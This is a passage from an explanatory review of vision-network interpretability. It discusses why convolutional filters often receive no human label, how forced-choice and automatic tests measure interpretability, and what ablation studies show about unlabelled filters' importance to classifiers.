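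Low scores may be partly due to the captions, which leave out visual detail. If a caption mentions only "brown texture", the language model is unlikely to recognise a feature for a particular kind of bark. The study also did not apply the test to the transformers' original units, so it does not show whether the autoencoders' features are easier or harder to interpret than those units.

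## Why might a filter that responds to one thing still get no name?

A filter that responds to only one thing can still go unnamed because of chance, the choice of pictures, or the lack of a suitable word. When researchers ask people to choose between two pictures instead of naming the filter, people often choose correctly, even for some filters whose pattern matches no obvious human concept. A small number of filters have nothing to name because they never respond.

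### How often chance decides

Suppose that each of a filter's ten top images in the AlexNet experiment shows the concept with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of passing the seven-in-ten test is the sum of the chances of exactly seven, eight, nine and ten matches:

P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), for k = 7 to 10

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of ten. For p = 0.6, the four terms are 0.215, 0.121, 0.040 and 0.006, which add up to 0.38.

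| Chance that an image shows the concept | Passes seven of ten | Two sets of ten give different results | Passes 70 of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 17% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 47% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 46% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 21% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 3% | over 99.9% |

A filter that shows its concept four times out of five fails the rule about one time in eight. The rule can also give one name to a filter that should have two. If the top images are split evenly between two concepts, each concept has a 17 per cent chance of reaching seven images. Both can't do so at once, so the filter gets a name about 34 per cent of the time.

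Real top images are not fully independent, because a collection may contain several photographs of the same scene. Suppose the ten images were five pairs of near-identical photographs. To pass, a filter would need four of the five pairs. Its chance of passing would be 34 per cent at p = 0.6 and 74 per cent at p = 0.8, and an evenly split filter would get a name 38 per cent of the time.

Chance alone can't explain why 78 per cent of the answers were "no". If every filter had shown a nameable concept with probability 0.8, only 12 per cent would have failed. To find out which filters failed by chance, researchers could show annotators two sets of ten images, one with the odd-ranked images and the other with the even-ranked ones. A filter that passed with one set and failed with the other would be a borderline case.

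### Pictures that lack the right thing

A filter that responds only to clarinets will fail the seven-in-ten test if the collection contains only six images of clarinets, because at least four of its top ten images must show something else. Something that appears in one photograph in 1,000 will appear about 50 times in a collection of 50,000, but probably at most once in a set of 500.

In the bird study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, some maps had too few similar ones to form a group. The study used only 44 to 60 photographs per species, and the researchers suggest that a larger set might solve the problem.

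The clearest reports of units that could be explained once they were tested with more varied images come from neuroscience. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, point out that studies of the visual brain have traditionally tested each neuron with hundreds or thousands of images, which may miss what it responds to best. They cite 2019 work in which neurons that had seemed uninterpretable proved clearly selective when tested with more diverse images.

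Lad and colleagues studied 205 neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system, and 438 in V1, an early stage. They used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each neuron's response, to screen 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For each neuron, they gave a language model detailed captions of the 15 images with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest, and had it describe what drove or suppressed the neuron. They checked each description by generating new pictures from it. For 96.1 per cent of V4 neurons, these pictures produced a higher predicted response than 95 per cent of natural images did. Random photographs did so for about 10 per cent of neurons.

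The result suggests that most of these neurons have a describable pattern, but the responses were predicted rather than recorded. The researchers also shifted, scaled and rotated the pictures to suit each neuron, which made the target easier to reach.

The equivalent check is easy to do for a classifier. Researchers can run an unnamed filter on a much larger and more varied image collection and see whether its new top images produce far stronger responses than the old ones. If they do, and annotators can name what these images share, the filter had no name because the original collection was too limited. This check is most likely to help with filters that annotators judged on small sets from a single class, and less likely to help if the first collection was already as broad as ImageNet.

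### Recognising a pattern without naming it

People may also see what a filter's top images have in common but be unable to put it into words. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues measured recognition separately from naming in the forced-choice experiments in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine strong and nine weak examples for a filter in InceptionV1, then picked which of two new photographs, one from each end of the filter's activation range, activated it strongly.

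In the first experiment, ten people were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs as examples and 82 per cent with synthetic images. Without examples, they scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants.

Borowski and colleagues also compared easy filters with difficult ones. The easy ones seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, while the difficult ones had very varied example images or features that did not match human concepts. The researchers were often surprised that participants had still chosen correctly, and could not explain how. Four participants reported that their first "gut feeling" about the synthetic images was the most reliable guide.

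This suggests that people can recognise some patterns they cannot name. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had proposed that their wheel, leg and paw filter responds to such a pattern. But participants in the forced-choice experiments never had to describe what they saw, so the results do not show how many filters were recognisable but unnameable. Participants can also do well in this test when the filter is polysemantic. If its example images show cats and cars, a participant who sees a new cat will choose it without finding anything that cats and cars share.

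*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* applied the same test to 767 filters and similar units from nine networks, seven of them convolutional. About 30 people judged each unit. With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time in every network. These scores are much higher than most naming rates, but the comparison is loose because guessing alone would be right half the time.

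Researchers could test this directly by asking the same people to choose between the pictures and then name the pattern. If people scored high on choosing but didn't agree on a name, and the contributions from the previous layer showed a single feature, the filter would be responding to one thing that people have no word for.

Researchers could also look for an unnamed filter's trigger by removing one element of a picture at a time until the response disappeared. They would not need a word for the trigger to find it this way. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another, leaving the rest of each scene in place. The responses of two ResNet-50 filters, labelled for volcanoes and steam trains, fell almost to zero.

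In a study by Lad and colleagues, pictures generated from descriptions of what suppresses a neuron pushed 97.6 per cent of V4 neurons into the lowest 5 per cent of their natural range, but only 56 per cent of V1 neurons. The researchers suggest that some of V1's simple features may be hard to put into words. But descriptions of what activates V1 neurons worked as well as those for V4, so simple features are not always hard to describe.

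### An automatic version of the test

Human trials are too expensive for whole networks. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two pictures look, which its developers had adjusted to match human judgements. For each of the two new pictures, the program calculates

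d = (average similarity to the strong examples) − (average similarity to the weak examples)

It then estimates the probability of a correct choice:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(d₁ − d₂)))

Here d₁ is the value for the picture that activates the filter and d₂ is the value for the other one. The constant α sets how quickly the probability p moves away from 0.5. Suppose the activating picture has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the other picture has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40. Then d₁ is 0.30 and d₂ is −0.05. Their difference is positive, so the program gives the right answer a probability above 0.5. The filter's score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

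The scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results from 2023, close to the maximum that noise in the human data would allow. The program also picked the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, giving average scores of 0.99 to the easiest and about 0.6 to the hardest. When 236 people then took the test, their results were close to these scores.

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Each network's average score was between about 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Most networks had similar scores for their easiest units and differed mainly in how many very hard ones they had. In the networks with the widest spread, the hard units formed a separate cluster with scores only slightly above 0.5.

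A missing word is unlikely to explain why units in this cluster have no name, since people could hardly recognise the pattern. The strong examples may have nothing visible in common, or the units may respond to something that neither DreamSim nor a person would notice, such as the border of the picture.

More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have lower average scores. Within a single ResNet-50, the average rose to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the training images and then fell. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder for people to interpret. That explanation would fit the scene-trained AlexNet whose conv5 layer had more filters for grass and sky early in training than later.

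### Correct choices from uninformative pictures

A participant can also choose correctly by elimination. If all the weak examples show corn and one of the new pictures does too, the other picture must be the answer. To test how much this matters, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Participants should learn almost nothing from these images about what activates the unit.

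If the task had required understanding the unit, people without informative examples would have scored about 50 per cent. Instead, 62 participants were right 60.0 per cent of the time on ResNet-50, and 46 were right 53.6 per cent of the time on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. With informative examples, the scores in the 2023 study were 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues point out that subtracting the new baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, at about 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

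The reversal depends on the method of correction. Suppose participants either know the answer or do as well as they would with uninformative examples. They would then have known the answer in (83 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 57.5 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 56.9 per cent for ViT-B/32, so the two networks would be practically equal.

The criticism weakens the forced-choice results but does not overturn them. The informative pictures still raised accuracy on ResNet-50 by 23 points. The problem is also largely absent from one of Borowski and colleagues' conditions, in which participants saw a single strongly activating photograph and no weak examples. They were right 73 per cent of the time, so people can recognise something of a filter's pattern from one picture. The automatic scores may be inflated like the human ones, because the program also compares each picture with the weak examples.

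### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between pictures with two tasks. In one, participants studied a feature's example images and clicked where they thought it would respond in a new picture. A score of 50 means the response at the clicked point was average for the picture, and 100 means it was the highest. In the other task, participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

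CLIP then measured how well each description matched the active regions of nine top images. These scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions of unrelated features averaged 0.19. A language model measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The study tested vision transformers using features from sparse autoencoders, so the results do not apply directly to convolutional filters. The researchers also chose features that were important to the networks' predictions. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images, and the other four are general-purpose networks.

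| Network | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Networks with better pointing scores also tended to have better-fitting descriptions, with a correlation of 0.84. However, Colin and colleagues show some individual features that people located accurately but described badly, as one would expect of a pattern that has no word.

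People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. An annotator's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a name is right. Letting annotators choose "not sure" may reveal their doubts, but it won't reveal mistakes they are confident about.

In a comparison of six networks, features were easier to locate and describe in those where they responded in small, concentrated areas. Colin and colleagues suggest that when a response spreads over most of a picture, people have to guess what the active regions share. This could also make some convolutional filters hard to name. But the 2023 study found no reliable relationship of this kind among its 767 units, using measures such as the local contrast of the activation map. A difference between networks may not explain differences between filters in the same layer.

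### What moderate responses would add

Oikarinen and Weng found that a filter's strongest responses do not reliably predict which images produce weaker ones. The 2023 study tested people on weaker responses by asking harder questions about ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method. The example images stayed the same, but the two new photographs came from less extreme parts of the unit's range. In the mildest version, the activating photograph still produced a stronger response than about 99 per cent of images. Even then, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to guessing. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

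The researchers considered whether the moderate responses might reflect different behaviour, which would make the harder test unfair. They found that the number of images falls smoothly as the response rises, with no separate peak at the top. That makes a sharp switch in behaviour less likely, but a filter could still respond to birds at one level and branches at another if the two ranges overlapped.

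Showing annotators images with a wider range of responses might help them name more filters. Suppose a filter responds to dogs facing left. All ten top images show dogs, and if the highlights fall on different parts of them, an annotator who doesn't notice the direction will answer "no". Adding pictures of dogs facing right, which produce much weaker responses, would make the pattern easier to spot.

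Borowski and colleagues' second experiment supports showing people weak examples alongside strong ones. Accuracy was 73 per cent with one strong example and 91 per cent with nine strong and nine weak ones. Using more examples and including weak ones both tended to help, and three participants said the weak images were important to their decisions. Annotators in the AlexNet experiment saw no weak examples. Researchers could retest the filters that received a "no" by showing new annotators images from the whole range of responses, then count how many filters gain a name that also predicts the responses to new images.

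### Filters that never respond

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a paper on removing unneeded units from networks, calls a unit inactive if its output is zero for every training image, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays that way. The ReLU makes this possible. The dark-to-light edge filter with columns of −1, 0 and 1 gives at most 30 when pixel values run from 0 to 10. If its bias fell to −31, the sum would always be negative, so the ReLU would output zero for every image. Small changes to the weights would then not affect the output, so training would have no signal to revive the filter.

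An inactive filter has no meaningful top images, because its activation is zero for every image. An annotator shown ten images with nothing highlighted could only answer "no".

Such filters exist in standard classifiers but are usually rare. Zimmermann and colleagues counted units whose average response varied by less than 0.00000001 over the whole ImageNet training set:

| Share of units with a constant response | Networks, out of 835 |
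| --- | --- |
| None | 256 |
| Above zero, up to 1% | 490 |
| Above 1%, up to 5% | 67 |
| Above 5% | 22 |

In nine networks out of ten, at most one unit in 100 is constant. If AlexNet's conv5 is similar, no more than two or three of its 256 filters are constant, far too few to explain most of the "no" answers. But the count leaves out filters that respond to only a handful of images, and these would be almost as hard to name.

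*Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) found maps in the first pooling layer of ResNet-34 that were zero for all validation images, and more of them than in a comparable network without ResNet's shortcut connections. *CRAFT* (2023), a paper on face recognition, found no inactive filters in the first layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but it judged this from pictures of the filters' weights. A filter can have a clear pattern in its weights and still never respond. Running the network on its training images and recording each filter's highest response shows whether a particular filter is inactive.

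### Near copies and combinations

A filter can go unnamed because it is a near copy of another filter. A procedure like Fong and Vedaldi's assigns each concept to a single filter, and the other filter may always match the concept slightly better. If each filter is labelled separately, near copies should get the same name. Network Dissection, for example, gave the label "tree" to six conv5 filters.

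AlexNet's conv5 offers some indirect evidence of such overlap. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tried to improve their part detectors by combining the best individual filters. On their scale from 0 to 100, these combinations averaged 18.8, slightly below the single best filter's 19.0. They found that the best individual filters often captured the same view of a part, so adding them brought more false detections and few new correct ones. This suggests redundancy, but filters that detect the same wheels, for example, may still respond differently to everything else.

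*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers an automatic measure of redundancy based on how similar in meaning different units' example images are. Similar examples can identify candidate duplicates, but a stricter test would compare two filters' activation maps position by position over a large collection of images. The maps of near copies would have a correlation close to 1, including where responses are moderate.

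Some filters also help detect something in combination even though they don't detect it well alone. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used a search program to choose combinations of filters, and 57 per cent of the filters it chose were not among the best individual ones. The combination for a cow's head scored 17.1 points more than the best single filter, and the one for a horse's leg scored 9.6 points more.

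A filter in a group that collectively detects legs might respond only to a leg seen from one angle, or to an outline that legs share with many other things. An annotator could reasonably answer "no" for that filter. Superposition would have a similar effect, because it spreads a feature over several filters. To confirm that an unnamed filter contributes, researchers could remove it from the group, let the program adjust the rest, and measure how much worse the group detects the part in new photographs.

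## Do unlabelled filters matter to the classifier's decisions?

Most unlabelled filters individually have little effect on the score of the class for which they lack a label. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested this in the AlexNet that their annotators had labelled. For an average class, about 200 of the 256 conv5 filters had no label, and fewer than two of those had a large effect on the class's score. The less influential filters have a larger effect together. When the researchers switched off all but the few most influential filters, the average score fell by 42 per cent.

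### Switching off one filter

To ablate a filter, researchers set its activation map to zero everywhere and run the rest of the network as usual. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues recorded the score of the correct class with and without each filter, and averaged the difference over all pictures of that class:

δ = (1 / N) × Σ (s − s′)

N is the number of pictures, s is a picture's score from the whole network and s′ is its score without the filter. Suppose three pictures of cars score 80, 70 and 60 with a filter and 70, 66 and 59 without it. The differences are 10, 4 and 1, so their mean, δ, is 5. δ is zero for a filter that makes no difference to the scores and negative for one that lowers them.

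The researchers called a filter discriminative for a class if its δ was more than twice the standard deviation of all 256 values. Classes had nine such filters on average, and cars had seven. The average of nine means little by itself because the cut-off is relative, and about six filters would pass it even if the 256 values were normally distributed noise around zero. But the paper's chart for cars shows a few filters far above the rest, and the group ablations confirm that the chosen filters are unusually influential.

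Classes share few of these filters. In total, 105 filters were discriminative for at least one of the 16 classes, and the other 151 were discriminative for none. The paper does not report how many of those 151 were also unlabelled in every class.

### Effects by type of label

Combining these results with the annotators' answers gives approximate counts for an average class:

| Annotators' answer | Filters out of 256 | Share of discriminative filters | Discriminative filters | Chance of being discriminative |
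| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic part | 18 | 40% | 3.6 | 20% |
| Background | 8 | 4% | 0.4 | 5% |
| Other | 26 | 30% | 2.7 | 11% |
| No | 200 | 18% | 1.6 | 0.8% |

The four shares add up to 92 per cent, and the rest is presumably "not sure". A filter with a part name was about 25 times as likely to be discriminative as one with no name.

Much of this difference comes from how the filters were labelled. A filter that responds only to wheels usually counts as unlabelled for cats, and ablating it hardly changes the cat score because its output on cat images is already close to zero. It therefore seems unimportant, even if ablating it would lower the bicycle score. A fairer test would use only filters that have no label in any class.

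The 1.6 unlabelled filters per class that do have a large effect are more informative. In each of these filter-class pairs, about 26 in total, the network relies on a response in which an annotator saw no consistent pattern. Some of these filters may be polysemantic, and others may respond to something people have no word for.

Discriminative background filters were even rarer, with about six pairs across all 16 classes. Other networks lose accuracy when researchers swap the background behind an object, but this result does not conflict with that finding because the crops contained little background.

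Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out one object part at a time in the images and measured the fall in score. For bicycles, the wheel was the only part that mattered much, and the most discriminative bicycle filters all responded on the wheels. Across the 105 parts, the fall in score had a correlation of 0.65 with how well conv5 filters detected the part and 0.87 with the part's size, so some of the effect may come from removing more of the picture.

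### Switching off many filters

The average score with all filters on was 69.2. Ablating a class's discriminative filters together lowered it by 48.6 points, and ablating all the others, about 247 filters, lowered it by 28.8. The drop averages 5.4 points per discriminative filter and 0.12 per remaining filter. The two drops add up to more than the original score, so they can't be read as shares of it.

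About 198 of the 247 other filters were unlabelled, and most of the remaining 49 or so had names. If all 247 had contributed equally, the unlabelled ones would account for about 23 of the 28.8 points. The named ones probably contributed more each, which would make the true figure lower. Nobody appears to have ablated the unlabelled filters as a group to measure their contribution.

Some of the damage may also come from the ablation itself, because the later layers learned to work with all 256 maps and never received input with 247 of them blank during training. The replacement value also matters. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing filters at their average value did more harm than fixing them at zero.

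### Filters that back each other up

Ablating one filter at a time can make a filter look unimportant because another one does the same job. Suppose that two wheel filters, A and B, each add 5 to a total t, which starts at −3, and that the network converts t into a probability for "car" with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−t)):

| Filters left on | t | Probability of "car" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 7 | 99.9% |
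| Either one | 2 | 88% |
| Neither | −3 | 5% |

Ablating either filter alone lowers the probability of "car" by 12 percentage points, but ablating both lowers it by 95. If researchers only count correct answers, each filter seems to contribute nothing, because the network still answers "car" without it. If they measured t instead, ablating one filter would lower it by 5 and ablating both would lower it by 10, so the backup would not hide either filter's contribution.

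Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a network with 30 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits. Removing two units together did more damage than the two separate removals combined. They also removed groups of similar filters from VGG-19, a 2014 classifier. One round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even after they had removed up to 80 per cent of the filters in a layer.

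In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a filter's contribution other filters in the same layer could supply without retraining. They ablated 2,720 filters one by one in ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 networks trained to sort small pictures into 100 categories. Where this did more than trivial damage, they replaced the missing output with an estimate calculated from eight other filters in the layer. The estimate helped in 84 per cent of cases, and the median recovery was 69 per cent of the damage. The other filters therefore held much of the same information, but the network did not use it until the researchers added the estimate.

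Backup from other filters can also hide the importance of named filters. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) proposed that filters which respond mainly to one class often seem unimportant because others in the layer can replace them. Without comparing how replaceable named and unnamed filters are, we cannot tell which group's importance is underestimated more when filters are removed one at a time.

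### Are selective filters more important?

Morcos and colleagues started a dispute about this question with a result that seemed to undermine the study of single filters. They rated each filter's selectivity as (A − B) / (A + B), the formula Gale and colleagues also used, where A is the filter's highest average response to any class and B is its average response to all other classes. They then ablated filters one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images rose across all classes combined.

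In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mainly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective filters were again no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining networks through highly selective units may be misleading.

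Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring the loss of accuracy for each class separately. They ablated filters in separate versions of AlexNet and ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and on 365 kinds of scene. One conv5 filter in the scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Without it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 filters, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

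Both sets of results can be true because overall accuracy is an average over classes. An average loss of 0.2 points over 365 classes is a total of about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that selectivity was a poor predictor of overall damage but a good predictor of damage in the worst-affected class.

Looking only at the worst-affected class can mislead, because the largest of 365 changes will be fairly big by chance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues checked this by ablating random mixtures of filters in the same way. The worst-affected class lost less than with real filters, so chance does not explain the result.

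The numbers therefore hardly conflict, and the remaining disagreement is about what "important" means. Someone shrinking a network can often drop a filter whose removal lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points, but an explanation of how the network recognises bedrooms has to include the bed filter.

Results also differ when several filters are ablated at once. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes a 2018 study, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, that reproduced the result of Morcos and colleagues for single ablations but, when it removed units cumulatively, found signs that selectivity helps. By contrast, *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that deleting such units improved classification in AlexNet and VGG-19, though the units were not convolutional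 filters.

These results don't settle how much unlabelled filters matter, because a filter can merit a label without being selective for a single class. In the AlexNet experiment, six of the 16 classes had wheels. A perfect wheel filter that averaged 10 for each of those six and zero for the rest would have A = 10 for its top class and B = 50 / 15 = 3.3 for the other 15, giving a selectivity of only 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features such as wheels.

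Zhou, Sun and colleagues also tested a measure closer to a label, the filter's best IoU with a concept in Network Dissection. Removing filters with a higher IoU tended to do more damage to accuracy on the worst-affected class, but the link was weaker than for selectivity. The concepts a filter matched also helped to predict which class its removal would affect most. A predictor trained on three AlexNets picked the right class out of 365 for 39 per cent of the filters in two others.

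### Twenty filters for each scene

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a similar test on the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that classified 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, they measured how accurately the network could tell that scene from all others, on a balanced test where guessing would be right half the time. They ranked the filters by how much ablating each one alone lowered this accuracy on the training pictures, then ablated groups of filters and tested the network on new pictures.

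| Filters ablated | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four filters responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results were similar for other scenes. Ablating a scene's 20 most important filters reduced average accuracy to 53.0 per cent, close to guessing, while ablating the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

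This makes the less important filters look more dispensable than they did in AlexNet, where ablating them lowered the score by 42 per cent. The different measures probably explain part of the gap, because a class's score can fall a long way before the network stops distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues also kept 20 filters instead of nine, though the two groups make up about the same share of their layers.

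The last column of the table shows that without the 492 filters, the network can hardly classify any other scenes. Each of the 365 scenes has its own top 20 filters, so the average filter is in the top 20 for about 14 scenes.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues also found that filters among the four most important for many scenes matched a concept better, as measured by IoU, than filters in the top four for one scene or none. This agrees with the AlexNet result that nameless filters tend to matter less, and extends it to a larger network and to labels that a program assigned.

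But the link between interpretability and importance could also arise because some concepts are rare. Bau, Zhu and colleagues counted the strongest 1 per cent of a filter's responses as its detections. If a concept covers only 0.03 per cent of the total picture area, even a filter that finds every instance can't have an IoU above 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.04. Such a rare concept is also likely to matter to few scenes. A filter for it would look both uninterpretable and unimportant, although the filter might be decisive for the one scene where the concept occurs.

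### Training a network to do without selective filters

Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but another network might learn the same task differently. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding average selectivity to the training loss. A parameter α controlled whether training pushed selectivity up or down, and how strongly.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and fell below it with further reductions. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting, to about 25 per cent at the strongest. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

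The networks' selectivity might have shifted into combinations of filters, where the measure would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combination in each layer and found that its selectivity had fallen too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it changed little.

A classifier can do well with filters that each respond a little to many classes, and such filters are probably hard to name. An ordinary AlexNet still relies on its bed filter to recognize bedrooms, even if a differently trained network could do without one. Class selectivity may also matter more while a network is learning than afterwards. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it was important in the first rounds of training.

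Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a related experiment in which, unlike Leavitt and Morcos, they labelled the filters in the altered network. While training an AlexNet on scenes, they switched off a random half of the conv5 filters for each batch of pictures, which discourages reliance on any single filter. Network Dissection could then label far fewer conv5 filters, yet accuracy was only 2 per cent lower. The unlabelled filters must have contributed much to that network's classifications.

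### Ablation in newer classifiers

Researchers have recently shifted from measuring how selective a filter is to measuring what it contributes and whether other filters could replace it. Safaai and colleagues permanently removed filters, choosing them either by how little information they carried about the correct answer or by how replaceable they were. Choosing by replaceability preserved more accuracy in all three of their main networks and in a smaller trial on the convolutional classifier ConvNeXt-T. A filter that carries little information about the answer may therefore not be safe to remove.

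The part of the image that a filter represents can also predict its influence. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked filters by how strongly each one's reconstruction of a Birman cat picture concentrated on the tail. Filters near the top of the ranking affected the classifier's predictions more than those near the bottom, and a ranking from one picture also predicted the filters' influence on pictures of other Birmans.

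A unit can respond strongly to a class without contributing much to the network's output for that class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) grouped the hidden units of a vision transformer by their responses and, separately, by their contributions to the output. Ablating groups based on contributions was better at disabling a chosen class. In the deeper half of the network, ablating the group whose responses best matched a class hurt other classes more than that class. If convolutional filters behave the same way, a name based on a filter's top images could describe those images accurately but still point to the wrong class as the one the filter contributes to.

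A filter's top images also don't show what lowers its response. *What is Missing?* (2026) found that all 512 filters it examined in VGG-19, and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, encode the absence of some concept. An unlabelled filter could therefore help a classifier by responding less when a particular concept is present.
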